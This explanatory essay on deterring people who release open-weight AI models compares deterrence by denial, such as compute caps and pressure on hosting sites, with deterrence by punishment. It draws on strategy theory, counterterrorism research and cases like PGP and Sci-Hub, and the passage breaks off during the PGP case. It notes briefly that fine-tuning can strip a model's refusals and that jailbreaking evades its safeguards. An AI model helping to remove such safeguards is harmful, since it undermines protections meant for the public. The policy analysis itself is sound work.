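# Deterrence by denial and by punishment against grassroots AI releasers

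## Basic ideas: denial, punishment and grassroots releasers

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Cold War strategists developed most of the theory with nuclear-armed states in mind, and they distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to punish whoever commits the act. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, so that there seems little point in trying. The same choice now arises with a very different adversary, grassroots AI releasers. These are individuals and loose groups, outside large firms and states, who train, modify or spread AI models that anyone can download. They often act on principle, believing that such models should be open to everybody. Some would welcome a trial, while others hide well enough that a court is unlikely to identify them.

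### Open weights and why nobody can recall them

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a file of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code secret and attaches a licence that forbids certain uses. Such a licence is hard to enforce because people who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, where by default the developer cannot see what they do. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it.

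Publication is also final. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop further downloads, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people who already have copies can keep them and share them peer to peer, directly from one computer to another. Releasing a corrected version does not help much, since nobody has to install it. The safeguards inside the file do not offer much protection either. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight models, users can get round them by training the model further or by jailbreaking it, which means wording a request so that the model complies when it would normally refuse.

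### What it takes to train, adapt, copy or run a model

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international expert assessment. Running without pause at 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform that many operations, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

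Most other things that people do with a model cost far less. Fine-tuning is brief extra training on a small set of examples, which changes how a finished model behaves and can remove its tendency to refuse requests. It normally requires the weights, though some firms let customers fine-tune a closed model on the firm's own servers and terms. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It does not require the original model's weights, so people can copy part of a closed model's ability through ordinary use. Running a model requires only the weights and enough memory to hold them.

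By a standard approximation, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token read or written. The table applies these figures to an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters on the same imaginary chip.

| Activity | Assumed scale | Compute | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
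| Training from scratch | 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 190 years |
| Distillation into a model a tenth of the size | 1 billion tokens, which the large model writes and the small one learns from | 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 3 days |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | 100 minutes |
| Running | an answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^14 FLOP | under a second |

The times are lower limits. Real chips run well below their top speed, and a model of this size, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than most single chips hold. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, can cut that to about 50 gigabytes. A distiller who wanted more of the large model's ability would also need more than a billion tokens. But the ratios are hard to dispute. On these assumptions, fine-tuning takes a millionth of the compute that training takes, and copying the file takes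 no training compute.

### Three grassroots roles

Someone who trains a model from scratch needs data, engineering skill and a lot of compute. They can buy or rent the hardware, or try decentralised training, in which many parties contribute machines to train one model over the ordinary internet. Compute access controls, meaning rules on who may buy, rent or assemble AI hardware, most directly affect this role.

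A modifier takes a model that someone else has published, fine-tunes it, shrinks it or strips out its refusals, and then publishes the result. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes that open weights bring significant savings on compute to the start-ups and researchers who build on them. A hobbyist with other aims saves just as much. A copier hosts the unchanged file or keeps it in circulation, which takes only a disk and an internet connection.

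Modifiers and copiers are both redistributors. They have nothing to spread until an upstream release, when the well-resourced organisation that trained the model publishes its weights, or until the weights are leaked or stolen. Distillers are harder to classify, because they run their own training process but take the ability from another model. How much a redistributor can spread therefore depends on how good the published models are, and in at least one field they are not far behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

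### Snyder's distinction

The terms denial and punishment come from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who used them in a 1959 monograph and developed them in *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961). Snyder wanted to bring together deterrence and defence, which writers on strategy had treated separately. In his account, deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Within deterrence, he distinguished the power to deny an enemy the territory it tries to take from the power to punish it with nuclear weapons.

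Denial is a more believable threat than punishment. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares the two, drawing on Snyder's monograph. Punishment threatens great damage but is unlikely to be carried out, whereas denial threatens less damage and is likely to be carried out. The attacker can also estimate the losses from denial fairly easily, unlike those from nuclear retaliation. Punishment was unlikely in the Cold War because a state that launched its missiles could expect missiles in return.

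A prosecutor has no such fear of a grassroots releaser, but has difficulty with attribution, which means establishing who committed an act with enough confidence to punish them. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. That finding concerns people who misuse models rather than those who publish them, but a releaser who posts under a pseudonym through an anonymising network is similarly hard to trace.

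### A decision rule

One inequality is enough to compare the two strategies. A person releases a model if

pB − k − qS > 0

where p is the chance that the release succeeds, B is the value the person places on success, k is the cost of trying, q is the chance that the authorities identify and punish them, and S is the sanction, measured by how bad it is for that person. Holding back counts as zero.

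This inequality is a compact version of a calculation common in the deterrence literature. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes an adversary who compares the expected value of defying a demand with that of complying, and who gives way when the threat makes defiance worth less than compliance. A denial threat cuts the benefits of defiance and a punishment threat raises its costs. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, instead treats denial as raising the defender's chance of countering the aggression, and punishment as raising the aggressor's costs. The inequality follows Nakao in having denial lower p, though denial often raises k as well. Punishment acts on q and S. Neither strategy changes B, which only persuasion or a change of circumstances would alter.

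The condition for release can be rearranged as p > (k + qS)/B. If nobody can identify the releaser, q is close to zero and even a severe sentence adds almost nothing to the right-hand side. If the releaser does not mind the sentence, S is close to zero and better detective work adds almost nothing either. For someone who wants to be a martyr, S is negative, so the threat of punishment is a reason to go ahead. A person with a very large B will try even when success is unlikely, so deterrence by denial requires controls that make p very low.

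Outsiders cannot easily tell what goes into B. Schaub distinguishes adversaries who act to change other people's behaviour from those who act mainly to strengthen support and cohesion within their own group. Releasers of the first kind gain only if people obtain and use the model, but those of the second kind may win standing among fellow believers just by trying. That part of the reward does not shrink as p falls, so it has the same effect as a reduction in k. The rule also assumes that the releaser weighs consequences and chooses deliberately, so it fits a planned release better than an impulsive upload.

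### How far the two overlap

Snyder conceded in 1959 that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment, and later writers have argued this more strongly. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023) objects that costs also play a significant part in denial, so "inflicting costs" cannot be what distinguishes punishment. The article instead sorts strategies by whether the deterrer threatens to use offensive means and whether it would use them before or after the unwanted act.

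The objection is fair, and k accounts for it in the rule. Schaub, following the historian Lawrence Freedman, divides the costs of acting into those of the act itself, those of overcoming an opponent's resistance, and those the opponent inflicts in return. For a releaser, k covers the first two and qS covers the third. Suppose a government requires cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents a large cluster. Some would-be trainers fail the check, so p falls. Others have to use front companies, which raises k. The records also help the police find whoever trained a model that later appears online, so q rises. Snyder noticed a similar effect in Europe, where American troops on the border served partly as a tripwire and, as Yamashita explains, made the threat of punishment more credible.

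The most workable way to sort such mixed measures is by timing. An identity check counts as denial because it happens before the release, even if it later helps the police, while a prosecution happens afterwards and counts as punishment.

### Deterrence and prevention

Denial can keep a model out of circulation by deterrence or by prevention. It deters a person who looks at the obstacles and never tries, and it prevents the release if the person tries and fails. Deterrence depends on what the person believes p to be, so a bluff can deter even though it prevents nothing. Prevention depends on the actual p, so a secret control can prevent a release, but it cannot deter anyone. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, blames much of the present confusion about denial on neglect of two traditions, coercion and control. Deterrence fits the first and prevention the second.

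Some scholars would go further and exclude denial from deterrence altogether. Richard Marsh, reviewing *Deterrence by Denial* (2021), edited by Alex Wilner and Andreas Wenger, singles out John Sawyer's chapter on terrorism. Sawyer argues that punishment is conditional ("if you do this, I will do that"), whereas denial is not, because the obstacles are already there. He prefers to call it "dissuasion by denial". Martin Libicki raises a more practical doubt in his chapter on cyberspace. Attackers can find out whether a target is impenetrable only by trying to get in, so good defences may stop them without having discouraged them. People who want to train a model are perhaps better informed, since the price of hardware is public, but they too may learn how strict a control is only when they run into it.

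It is also hard to tell afterwards which of the two has happened. Marsh complains that the book's case studies of Israeli and Japanese missile defence never connect the defences to an enemy's decision to hold back. A year without releases under compute controls would be just as hard to interpret, because people might have given up, failed, or never wanted to try. The difference matters because someone who has failed can try again when hardware gets cheaper. Under the rule, a would-be martyr may attempt a release even with no chance of success, provided that the expected reward from punishment exceeds k. Denial could still prevent that person's release, but not the attempt.

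### The dispute

Advocates of denial hold that the only way to stop committed or untraceable releasers is to keep the capability out of their reach, through compute access controls and limits on what well-resourced firms publish. Defenders of punishment and legal pressure reply that the law still influences many releasers and the intermediaries they rely on, such as hosting sites. Critics of restriction think that it mostly delays less determined people, while determined ones find a substitute, another model or tool with roughly the same capability. The disagreement depends on whether grassroots groups can train capable models themselves, how long denial lasts as training costs fall, whether these groups matter mainly as redistributors, and whether limits on large firms can be maintained.

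## The case for denial

The case for denial starts from the decision rule that a person releases a model if pB − k − qS > 0. Advocates of denial argue that for some releasers, no threat of punishment can change the result.

### The argument in premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The threat of punishment works only through q, the chance of punishment, and S, how bad it is for the releaser.
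2. Anonymity drives q towards zero.
3. For someone who values martyrdom or publicity, S is zero or negative.
4. One successful release is enough, because copies persist and nobody can recall them.
5. Apart from persuasion, which would have to change B, this leaves only p, the chance of success, and k, the cost of trying.

So a government that wants to stop such people has to lower p or raise k, which means keeping the capability out of their reach.

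The premise about q and S is true by construction. The premises about anonymity and martyrdom are empirical. They describe particular people rather than everyone who publishes a model, and the argument assumes that some such people exist.

The case for denial depends heavily on the fact that model files can be copied. A threat that stops nine burglars in ten prevents roughly nine-tenths of the burglaries. But if ten people hold the same model file and a threat stops nine of them, the tenth can still supply everybody. Criminal law usually deters only some offenders, and partial deterrence is worth much less against releases than against theft.

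### Three releasers compared

Suppose that three people each value a successful release at 10 (B = 10) and the burden of an attempt at 1 (k = 1), in arbitrary units, and that each has a 90% chance of success (p = 0.9). They differ only in how likely the authorities are to punish them and how much they would mind being punished. A person goes ahead if the score is above zero.

| Releaser | q | S | Score at p = 0.9 | Score at p = 0.05 |
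|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and ordinary | 0.5 | 20 | −2 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous | 0.02 | 20 | 7.6 | −0.9 |
| Welcomes the sanction | 0.5 | −2 | 9 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.9, punishment deters the named releaser, whose score is 9 − 1 − 10 = −2. The same sentence carries an expected loss of only 0.4 for the anonymous releaser, who scores 7.6. Doubling the sentence would lower that score to 7.2, and it would have to be twenty times as severe to bring the score to zero. For the person who welcomes the sanction, an even chance of a trial raises the score by 1, to 9.

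Now suppose controls cut p to 0.05. The anonymous releaser's score drops to −0.9, so that person gives up. The would-be martyr still scores 0.5 and therefore tries, so denial usually prevents this person's release but doesn't deter the attempt.

Partial controls achieve little in this example. If controls only halved p, to 0.45, the anonymous releaser would still score 3.1 and would give up only if p fell below 0.14. Raising the cost of an attempt, k, can deter people whom poor odds do not. At p = 0.05, the would-be martyr gives up once k rises above 1.5.

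That person's score also assumes that the trial comes whether or not the release succeeds. If the authorities punished only successful releases, the expected reward from punishment would fall from 1 to 0.05 and the score would be −0.45. A cloud company might therefore deter such a person by quietly turning them down as a customer, even though a public prosecution for a failed attempt would have encouraged them.

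Denial looks weaker when many people try, especially if their attempts succeed or fail independently. If each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent after ten attempts, 64 per cent after twenty and over 99 per cent after a hundred. Because copies are permanent, which is also a strong argument against relying on punishment, denial has to meet a very high standard. Attempts are unlikely to be independent, however. If people fail because none of them can get a large cluster of chips, a hundred attempts may be no more likely to produce a success than one. Denial should therefore work better when it rests on a scarce physical input than when it rests on checks that each new applicant has a fresh chance of passing.

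### Counterterrorism and the undeterrable

Terrorism specialists faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush told graduating cadets at West Point in 2006 that terrorists had no borders to protect and could not be deterred. Sceptics of deterrence argued that a group without territory has no "return address" at which to aim a threat, and that a fighter who expects paradise does not fear death. These reasons correspond closely to q and S. The comparison with releasers concerns only the logic of threats, not the morality of publishing a model, which is not an act of violence.

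Most of the specialists rejected the sceptics' conclusion. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Davis and Jenkins (2002) accepted that fanatics may be impossible to deter but thought that other members of a terrorist system may be open to influence. They did not expect inducements to work on anyone as committed as Osama bin Laden. But a terrorist organisation also relies on smugglers and suppliers, many of whom work for money and would rather stay out of prison. Davis and Jenkins also recommended putting at risk whatever the terrorists themselves value.

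Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, put more emphasis on terrorist groups' political aims. They argue that governments have their best chance of splitting a global terrorist network if they can threaten those aims. A group that cares mainly about a local cause may stay out of a wider campaign if joining would mean losing that cause.

Later research broadly supports the view that few of the people involved are wholly undeterrable. Even leaders who praise martyrdom often try to avoid being killed. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, Israel passed lists of wanted men to the Palestinian Authority, and some of them went into custody voluntarily to avoid attack. In the decision rule, S was large and positive for these men, even though their movement celebrated death.

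The evidence on denial is mixed. Suicide attacks on Israeli forces in Lebanon fell sharply after 1985. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari told the US House of Representatives that defensive measures had stopped most of them, and that the organisers abandoned a method that was not working. This is deterrence by denial as Snyder described it. But the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman pointed to the 2006 plot to detonate liquid explosives on transatlantic flights, which targeted airliners even though they are among the best protected civilian targets. In 2008 four gunmen attacked the heavily guarded US consulate in Istanbul, and three of them died outside the entrance. The Turkish commentator Ihsan Bal thought they chose the building because an attack there would draw the world's attention. If he was right, they gained much of what they wanted despite a very low p, like the would-be martyr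 in the example.

How far these findings apply to model releases depends on how many people a release requires. A bombing campaign takes money, safe houses and materials, so deterring the people who supply them can cripple it. Training a capable model from scratch is similar, since it requires hardware sellers or cloud companies, and usually collaborators, most of whom have something to lose. But one person with the file and an internet connection can copy a model alone, so deterring that person's associates does little to prevent it.

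Work on terrorism also gives reason to doubt the premise that only p and k are left. Some scholars recommend delegitimisation, or attacking the beliefs that make violence seem justified, which in effect lowers B. In 2007 Sayyid Imam Sharif, an early al-Qaeda ideologue, publicly argued against much of the killing he had once supported. By the following year al-Qaeda was spending half its airtime defending its legitimacy. The nearest equivalent for AI would be respected open-source developers arguing that a particular model should stay unpublished. They might sway committed releasers more than a prosecutor could. But persuasion has to reach nearly everyone who holds the file, so an advocate of denial can accept that it helps and still consider it insufficient.

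### Attribution in cyberspace

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye described cyber threats as plentiful, often ambiguous and difficult to attribute, which weakens any threat to retaliate. He distinguished four ways of preventing harm: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Under entanglement, attackers would also hurt themselves, because they depend on the systems or relationships they damage. Nye argued that poor attribution does not strictly hinder denial, entanglement or norms.

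This supports the case for denial up to a point. Denial does not require identifying the releaser, since a shortage of chips stops an anonymous trainer as well as a named one. But Nye's list also includes norms and entanglement, which p and k do not cover. A norm can restrain anonymous people if they accept it, and entanglement can restrain them if they would suffer from the misuse of what they release. Neither is likely to have much effect on someone who regards publication as a duty.

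Nye also thought nuclear deterrence was a misleading model for cyberspace. He compared most cyberattacks to crime, which governments deter imperfectly, and advised policymakers to focus on the most important attacks. The equivalent for AI would be to reserve strict denial for the most dangerous capabilities.

### Limiting capabilities instead of intentions

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating great powers differently from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Among the great powers they expect a standoff, in which each holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. This kind of deterrence works by influencing what a state intends to do. Rogue actors are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what they are able to do.

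Their nonproliferation chapter borrows from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would guard the weights of their best models against theft and leaks, build safeguards into the models they sell access to, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who want dangerous capabilities for legitimate work.

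Like the argument in premises, the chapter relies on the permanence of open-weight releases. It describes the weights of a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction as "irreversibly proliferated" once they are public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make biological weapons. They suggest an international agreement not to release models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist, rather than a general ban on open weights.

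The chapter also discusses people who would release weights on principle, but they are employees of AI companies. Some believe in unrestricted access to technology, and others believe that AI systems should be free. To stop them, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend stricter vetting, programmes to detect insider threats, and giving staff access to weights only if their work requires it. They think companies can realistically protect themselves against such insiders and against well-resourced terrorists. They advise against trying to keep out the most capable intelligence services, because doing so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers.

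This scheme still includes punishment. Anyone found with unauthorised chips would face fines or criminal charges, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. Developers are named organisations with money to lose, so they resemble the actors in the first row of the table, where punishment works. Hendrycks and colleagues expect denial, through layers of imperfect controls, to buy time for societies to protect their infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

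The chapter does not discuss grassroots groups outside the companies. Applying its reasoning to them requires the further assumptions that some of these people are as hard to deter as the rogue actors it covers, and that a model they released would reach people who intend harm. The second assumption is easier to defend, because a public file is available to everyone, whatever the uploader's motives. The first depends on who the releasers are, and evidence about terrorists cannot establish that.

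### A treaty with compute caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned that advanced AI may escape human control. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a secondary concern. The United States and China would lead the coalition and verify each other's compliance.

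| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be registered and kept in a monitored facility |
| Research on cheaper or decentralised training of general AI | Monitored or banned |

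The limits on cluster size and on training are meant to work together. The largest cluster allowed without registration is sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this cluster, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Its owners could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run from scratch would be impractically slow. They would reach 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold at which further training of an existing model is banned, in about ten weeks, so the limit on cluster size is a weaker barrier to heavy modification than to training from scratch.

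Most modification would not come near that limit anyway. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute at which monitoring begins, and distillation took less than a thirtieth. An unregistered cluster could have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold six copies of that model.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and note that the weights of many such models will already be public. They concede that nobody can feasibly prevent people from using those models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them. That gap may be acceptable if the aim is only to stop superintelligence, but it is serious for anybody who wants to stop a hobbyist from removing a model's refusals.

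The treaty focuses less on non-state actors than on states. Its nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at countries that stay outside it, and individuals appear mainly in the plans for finding chips. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of hardware, and authorities would watch the black market and the repair trade. Tracking software on the chips would be more useful against private individuals than against governments. Under the draft, countries would also make reasonable efforts to notice when someone assembles a large cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, while those below 100 may be quite difficult. In their timetable, registration extends to clusters of sixteen chips only in the second year and never to single chips.

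The restrictions on research would stop people from getting around the compute caps. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, a fixed cap protects less each year. Decentralised training could also move the work outside monitored buildings. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

Here the draft relies on punishment. Each country would impose penalties severe enough to deter its researchers, and Scher and colleagues expect the law to have a large effect because most researchers want to obey it and keep their jobs. They also suggest paying experts to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. This approach is plausible for identifiable people with careers, but least convincing for pseudonymous contributors to a decentralised training project, whose q may be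 close to zero.

The most detailed plan for denial depends in part on threats of punishment, which committed or untraceable releasers can ignore. It would also need a political commitment that Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist.

### Which releasers the controls would reach

Neither proposal is designed specifically to stop grassroots releasers, and if extended to them, the proposals would affect each role differently. A group that wants to train a large model from scratch would face the treaty's caps. The caps would lower the group's p, and having to hide a cluster would raise its k.

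The caps would have almost no effect on someone who copies or lightly modifies a model that is already public. For that person, p is close to one and k is close to zero with or without a compute rule. Denial can stop redistributors only by preventing the original release or leak. The proposed line at expert virology would do this for one dangerous capability, if every organisation able to train such a model observed it.

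## The case for punishment and legal pressure

Defenders of punishment and legal pressure think the case for denial overstates the importance of people whom no threat can deter. Most people who release models can be identified and have jobs and funders, and a group able to train a large model is particularly easy to find. Even anonymous releasers usually depend on hosting sites and cloud companies, which obey court orders. On this view, governments should use the law against the people and companies they can reach before they restrict what everybody else may build or publish.

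### People with something to lose

Someone who publishes a useful model normally wants credit for it. Researchers need publications to get jobs, and start-ups give models away to attract customers and investors. Signing the work raises q, the chance of punishment, because the police don't have to work out who released the model. A career also raises S, the harm that punishment does to the releaser, because a convicted researcher could lose a job, a visa or a grant in addition to being sentenced.

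The public debate over open weights offers some support for this picture. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites comments submitted to the US government by the software company Databricks, the model developer Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that began as volunteers on a chat server. They described the benefits of openness under their own names, so prosecutors could easily find them. But people in hiding do not respond to government consultations, so the comments are weak evidence of how many such people there are. The claim that would-be martyrs are a small minority is plausible but still a guess.

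### Ability to train and exposure to punishment

As a training project grows, more people and records can connect it to its organisers, so q rises. Training the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would take about 2,300 chips running at full speed for a month. A group that rents the chips has a contract and a bill, while a group that buys them has invoices and a large electricity connection. Either group also needs donors or investors, and engineers who probably have jobs in the industry. S also rises as a project grows, because the group has more money and more careers to lose.

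EleutherAI fits this pattern, though it is only one example. Its members trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave and published it under their own names in 2022. Decentralised training could weaken the link by spreading the hardware among many contributors, but the project's organisers may still be easy to identify.

Legal threats are more likely to stop a project that needs many collaborators than one that a single person can carry out. Suppose a threat gives each person an even chance of dropping out, independently of the others. If a training project needs all ten of its members, the chance that everyone stays is about one in a thousand. But if ten people each hold a copy of a finished model and any of them can publish it, the chance that at least one does is about 999 in a thousand. Real projects can replace people who leave,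 which improves their odds, but the same law could still stop many training projects and hardly any leaks.

This is probably the strongest argument for punishment, but it applies to mostly the same people as compute access controls. If a government already limits access to large clusters, threatening to prosecute trainers would add a second barrier. The threat would do much less to deter anonymous copiers, whom the existing controls also miss.

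### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. In *Deterrence*, Nagin restates and sharpens the conclusion of his 2013 review of the evidence. He argues that the likelihood of being caught by the police deters more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide for policymakers from the US National Institute of Justice, lists this finding first.

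Longer sentences had little effect in most of the studies that Nagin finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors pursued much longer sentences for felons who committed gun crimes, with no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which set a prison sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious offence, had somewhat more effect. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes than among a comparable group with one, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

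The evidence on policing is more encouraging. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls reporting crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. To deter people, a certain punishment must still be unpleasant, but it need not be drastic. In another trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.

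The decision rule treats q and S as interchangeable, because doubling either one doubles qS. Nagin suggests a reason why they might not be. Arrest can bring informal costs, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, whatever a court later decides. To include these, qS can be replaced by

a(I + cS)

where a is the chance of arrest, I is the informal cost of arrest, c is the chance that an arrest leads to a sentence, and S is how bad the sentence is. Suppose I = 10, c = 0.5 and S = 20. An anonymous releaser with a 2 per cent chance of arrest then faces an expected cost of 0.4, as in the earlier example. Doubling the sentence raises this to 0.6, while doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 0.8.

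Neither comes close to deterring this person, whose expected gain from releasing the model was 8. Preventing the release through the threat of punishment alone would take a 40 per cent chance of arrest, or 27 per cent if the sentence were doubled. Long sentences are therefore mostly wasted when attribution is poor, and governments would do better to spend the money on investigators. Modest penalties may be enough to deter people who publish under their own names.

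Informal costs (I) also depend on whose opinion the releaser cares about. An arrest that horrifies an employer may impress fellow believers, in which case I is negative. Persuasion within open-source communities could raise I.

Nagin's evidence comes mostly from street crime, and he gives a reason to be careful about extending it to other offences. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on whether police are visible, changed less. Uploading a file is more like fraud than robbery in this respect. Nagin also thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence prevents offences, and only secondarily by catching offenders afterwards. The nearest online equivalent to a sentinel is a hosting company that checks uploads, and it deters partly by denial.

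Sweden provided a more direct test in April 2009, when a new copyright law suddenly made punishment for illegal file sharing more likely. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform. They estimate that the law cut internet traffic by 16 per cent and raised music sales by 36 per cent over the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. People seem to have responded to the risk they expected, then adjusted once they learned the actual risk. A Swedish court also convicted the operators of The Pirate Bay in April 2009, which may have added to the initial fear.

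French evidence is less consistent. Under a 2009 law known as Hadopi, people received two warnings for illegal sharing and faced legal action after a third offence. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier estimate that the law increased digital music sales by about 25 per cent. But a survey of French internet users, included in *Studies on file sharing*, a collection of research compiled by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, found no substantial deterrent effect. Better-informed users moved from the monitored networks to other channels. Both results could be right if the law mainly changed the behaviour of people who knew little about the alternatives.

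### Hosts, cloud companies and payment services

An anonymous releaser may still depend on companies that can be identified. MacCarthy (2026) makes this argument in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, an online publication. The US government has a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently excludes those with open weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would include them and ban any model that failed.

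He answers the objection that such a ban would be pointless because published weights spread around the world within minutes and only law-abiding companies would obey. Governments prohibit guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, he replies, even though some people break those laws. He also argues that anyone who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach these companies. A ban would therefore drive dangerous models "underground" and make them as unattractive to ordinary businesses as other dark web services, though he doesn't claim it would eliminate them.

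MacCarthy thinks the real gap in enforcement is companies, customers and computing facilities outside American jurisdiction. He proposes co-operation with China on narrow common interests, such as preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

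The case for legal pressure is convincing for businesses, which rarely want to build a product on an illegal file. It is weaker for determined individuals, who can share weights without a platform, as they did with Meta's leaked LLaMA model in 2023. A well-equipped private machine can hold a compressed copy of a 100-billion-parameter model. A compressed model ten times larger would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, so its users would be more likely to rent hardware, but the cloud company would still have to find out what they were running.

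Payment companies can also apply pressure, though mainly to people who need income. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing modified image-generating models, banned models designed to depict real people after payment companies pressured it. Within a couple of months, users had copied thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. Civitai needed to take card payments, but these volunteers were giving files away, so payment companies could not pressure them in the same way.

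Pressure on intermediaries combines the two strategies. A court that threatens a hosting company with a fine is using punishment, and the threat is credible because the company has an address and assets. When the company complies, it practices denial by blocking the upload or removing it before it spreads widely. This lowers p, and having to find another host raises k. The approach doesn't depend on identifying the releaser, but it uses a method that advocates of denial already recommend. The remaining disagreement is over where to apply that method. Compute controls act before a model exists, while pressure on hosts limits how far a finished model circulates.

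### Four earlier distributors

Several people have faced legal action for distributing files on principle. Their cases show what happened to both the distributors and the files.

| Case | Act | Sanction | Did the material stay available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Phil Zimmermann wrote a strong encryption program and gave it to friends; someone posted it online in 1991 | Three-year investigation, no charges | Yes, worldwide |
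| The Pirate Bay | Four Swedes ran or financed a site that helped people find pirated files | Prison terms of 4 to 12 months and damages of about 46 million kronor | Yes, with interruptions |
| Sci-Hub | Alexandra Elbakyan put tens of millions of research papers online without publishers' permission | US judgments of $15 million and $4.8 million, plus injunctions | Yes, at changing addresses |
| 3D-printed guns | Cody Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, posted plans for a plastic pistol in 2013 | A government demand to remove the files, then years of litigation | Yes, on other sites |

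American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), spread across the internet anyway. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes his lawyer, who described giving the program to friends as "a political statement". Zimmermann maintained throughout that he did not put it on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Prosecutors announced in January 1996 that they would not charge anyone over the posting, and did not explain why. The civil-liberties group CDT (1996) called this a victory but warned that fundamental privacy issues remained. Zimmermann seems to have gained standing rather than lost it, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gave him an award in 1995 while he was still under investigation.

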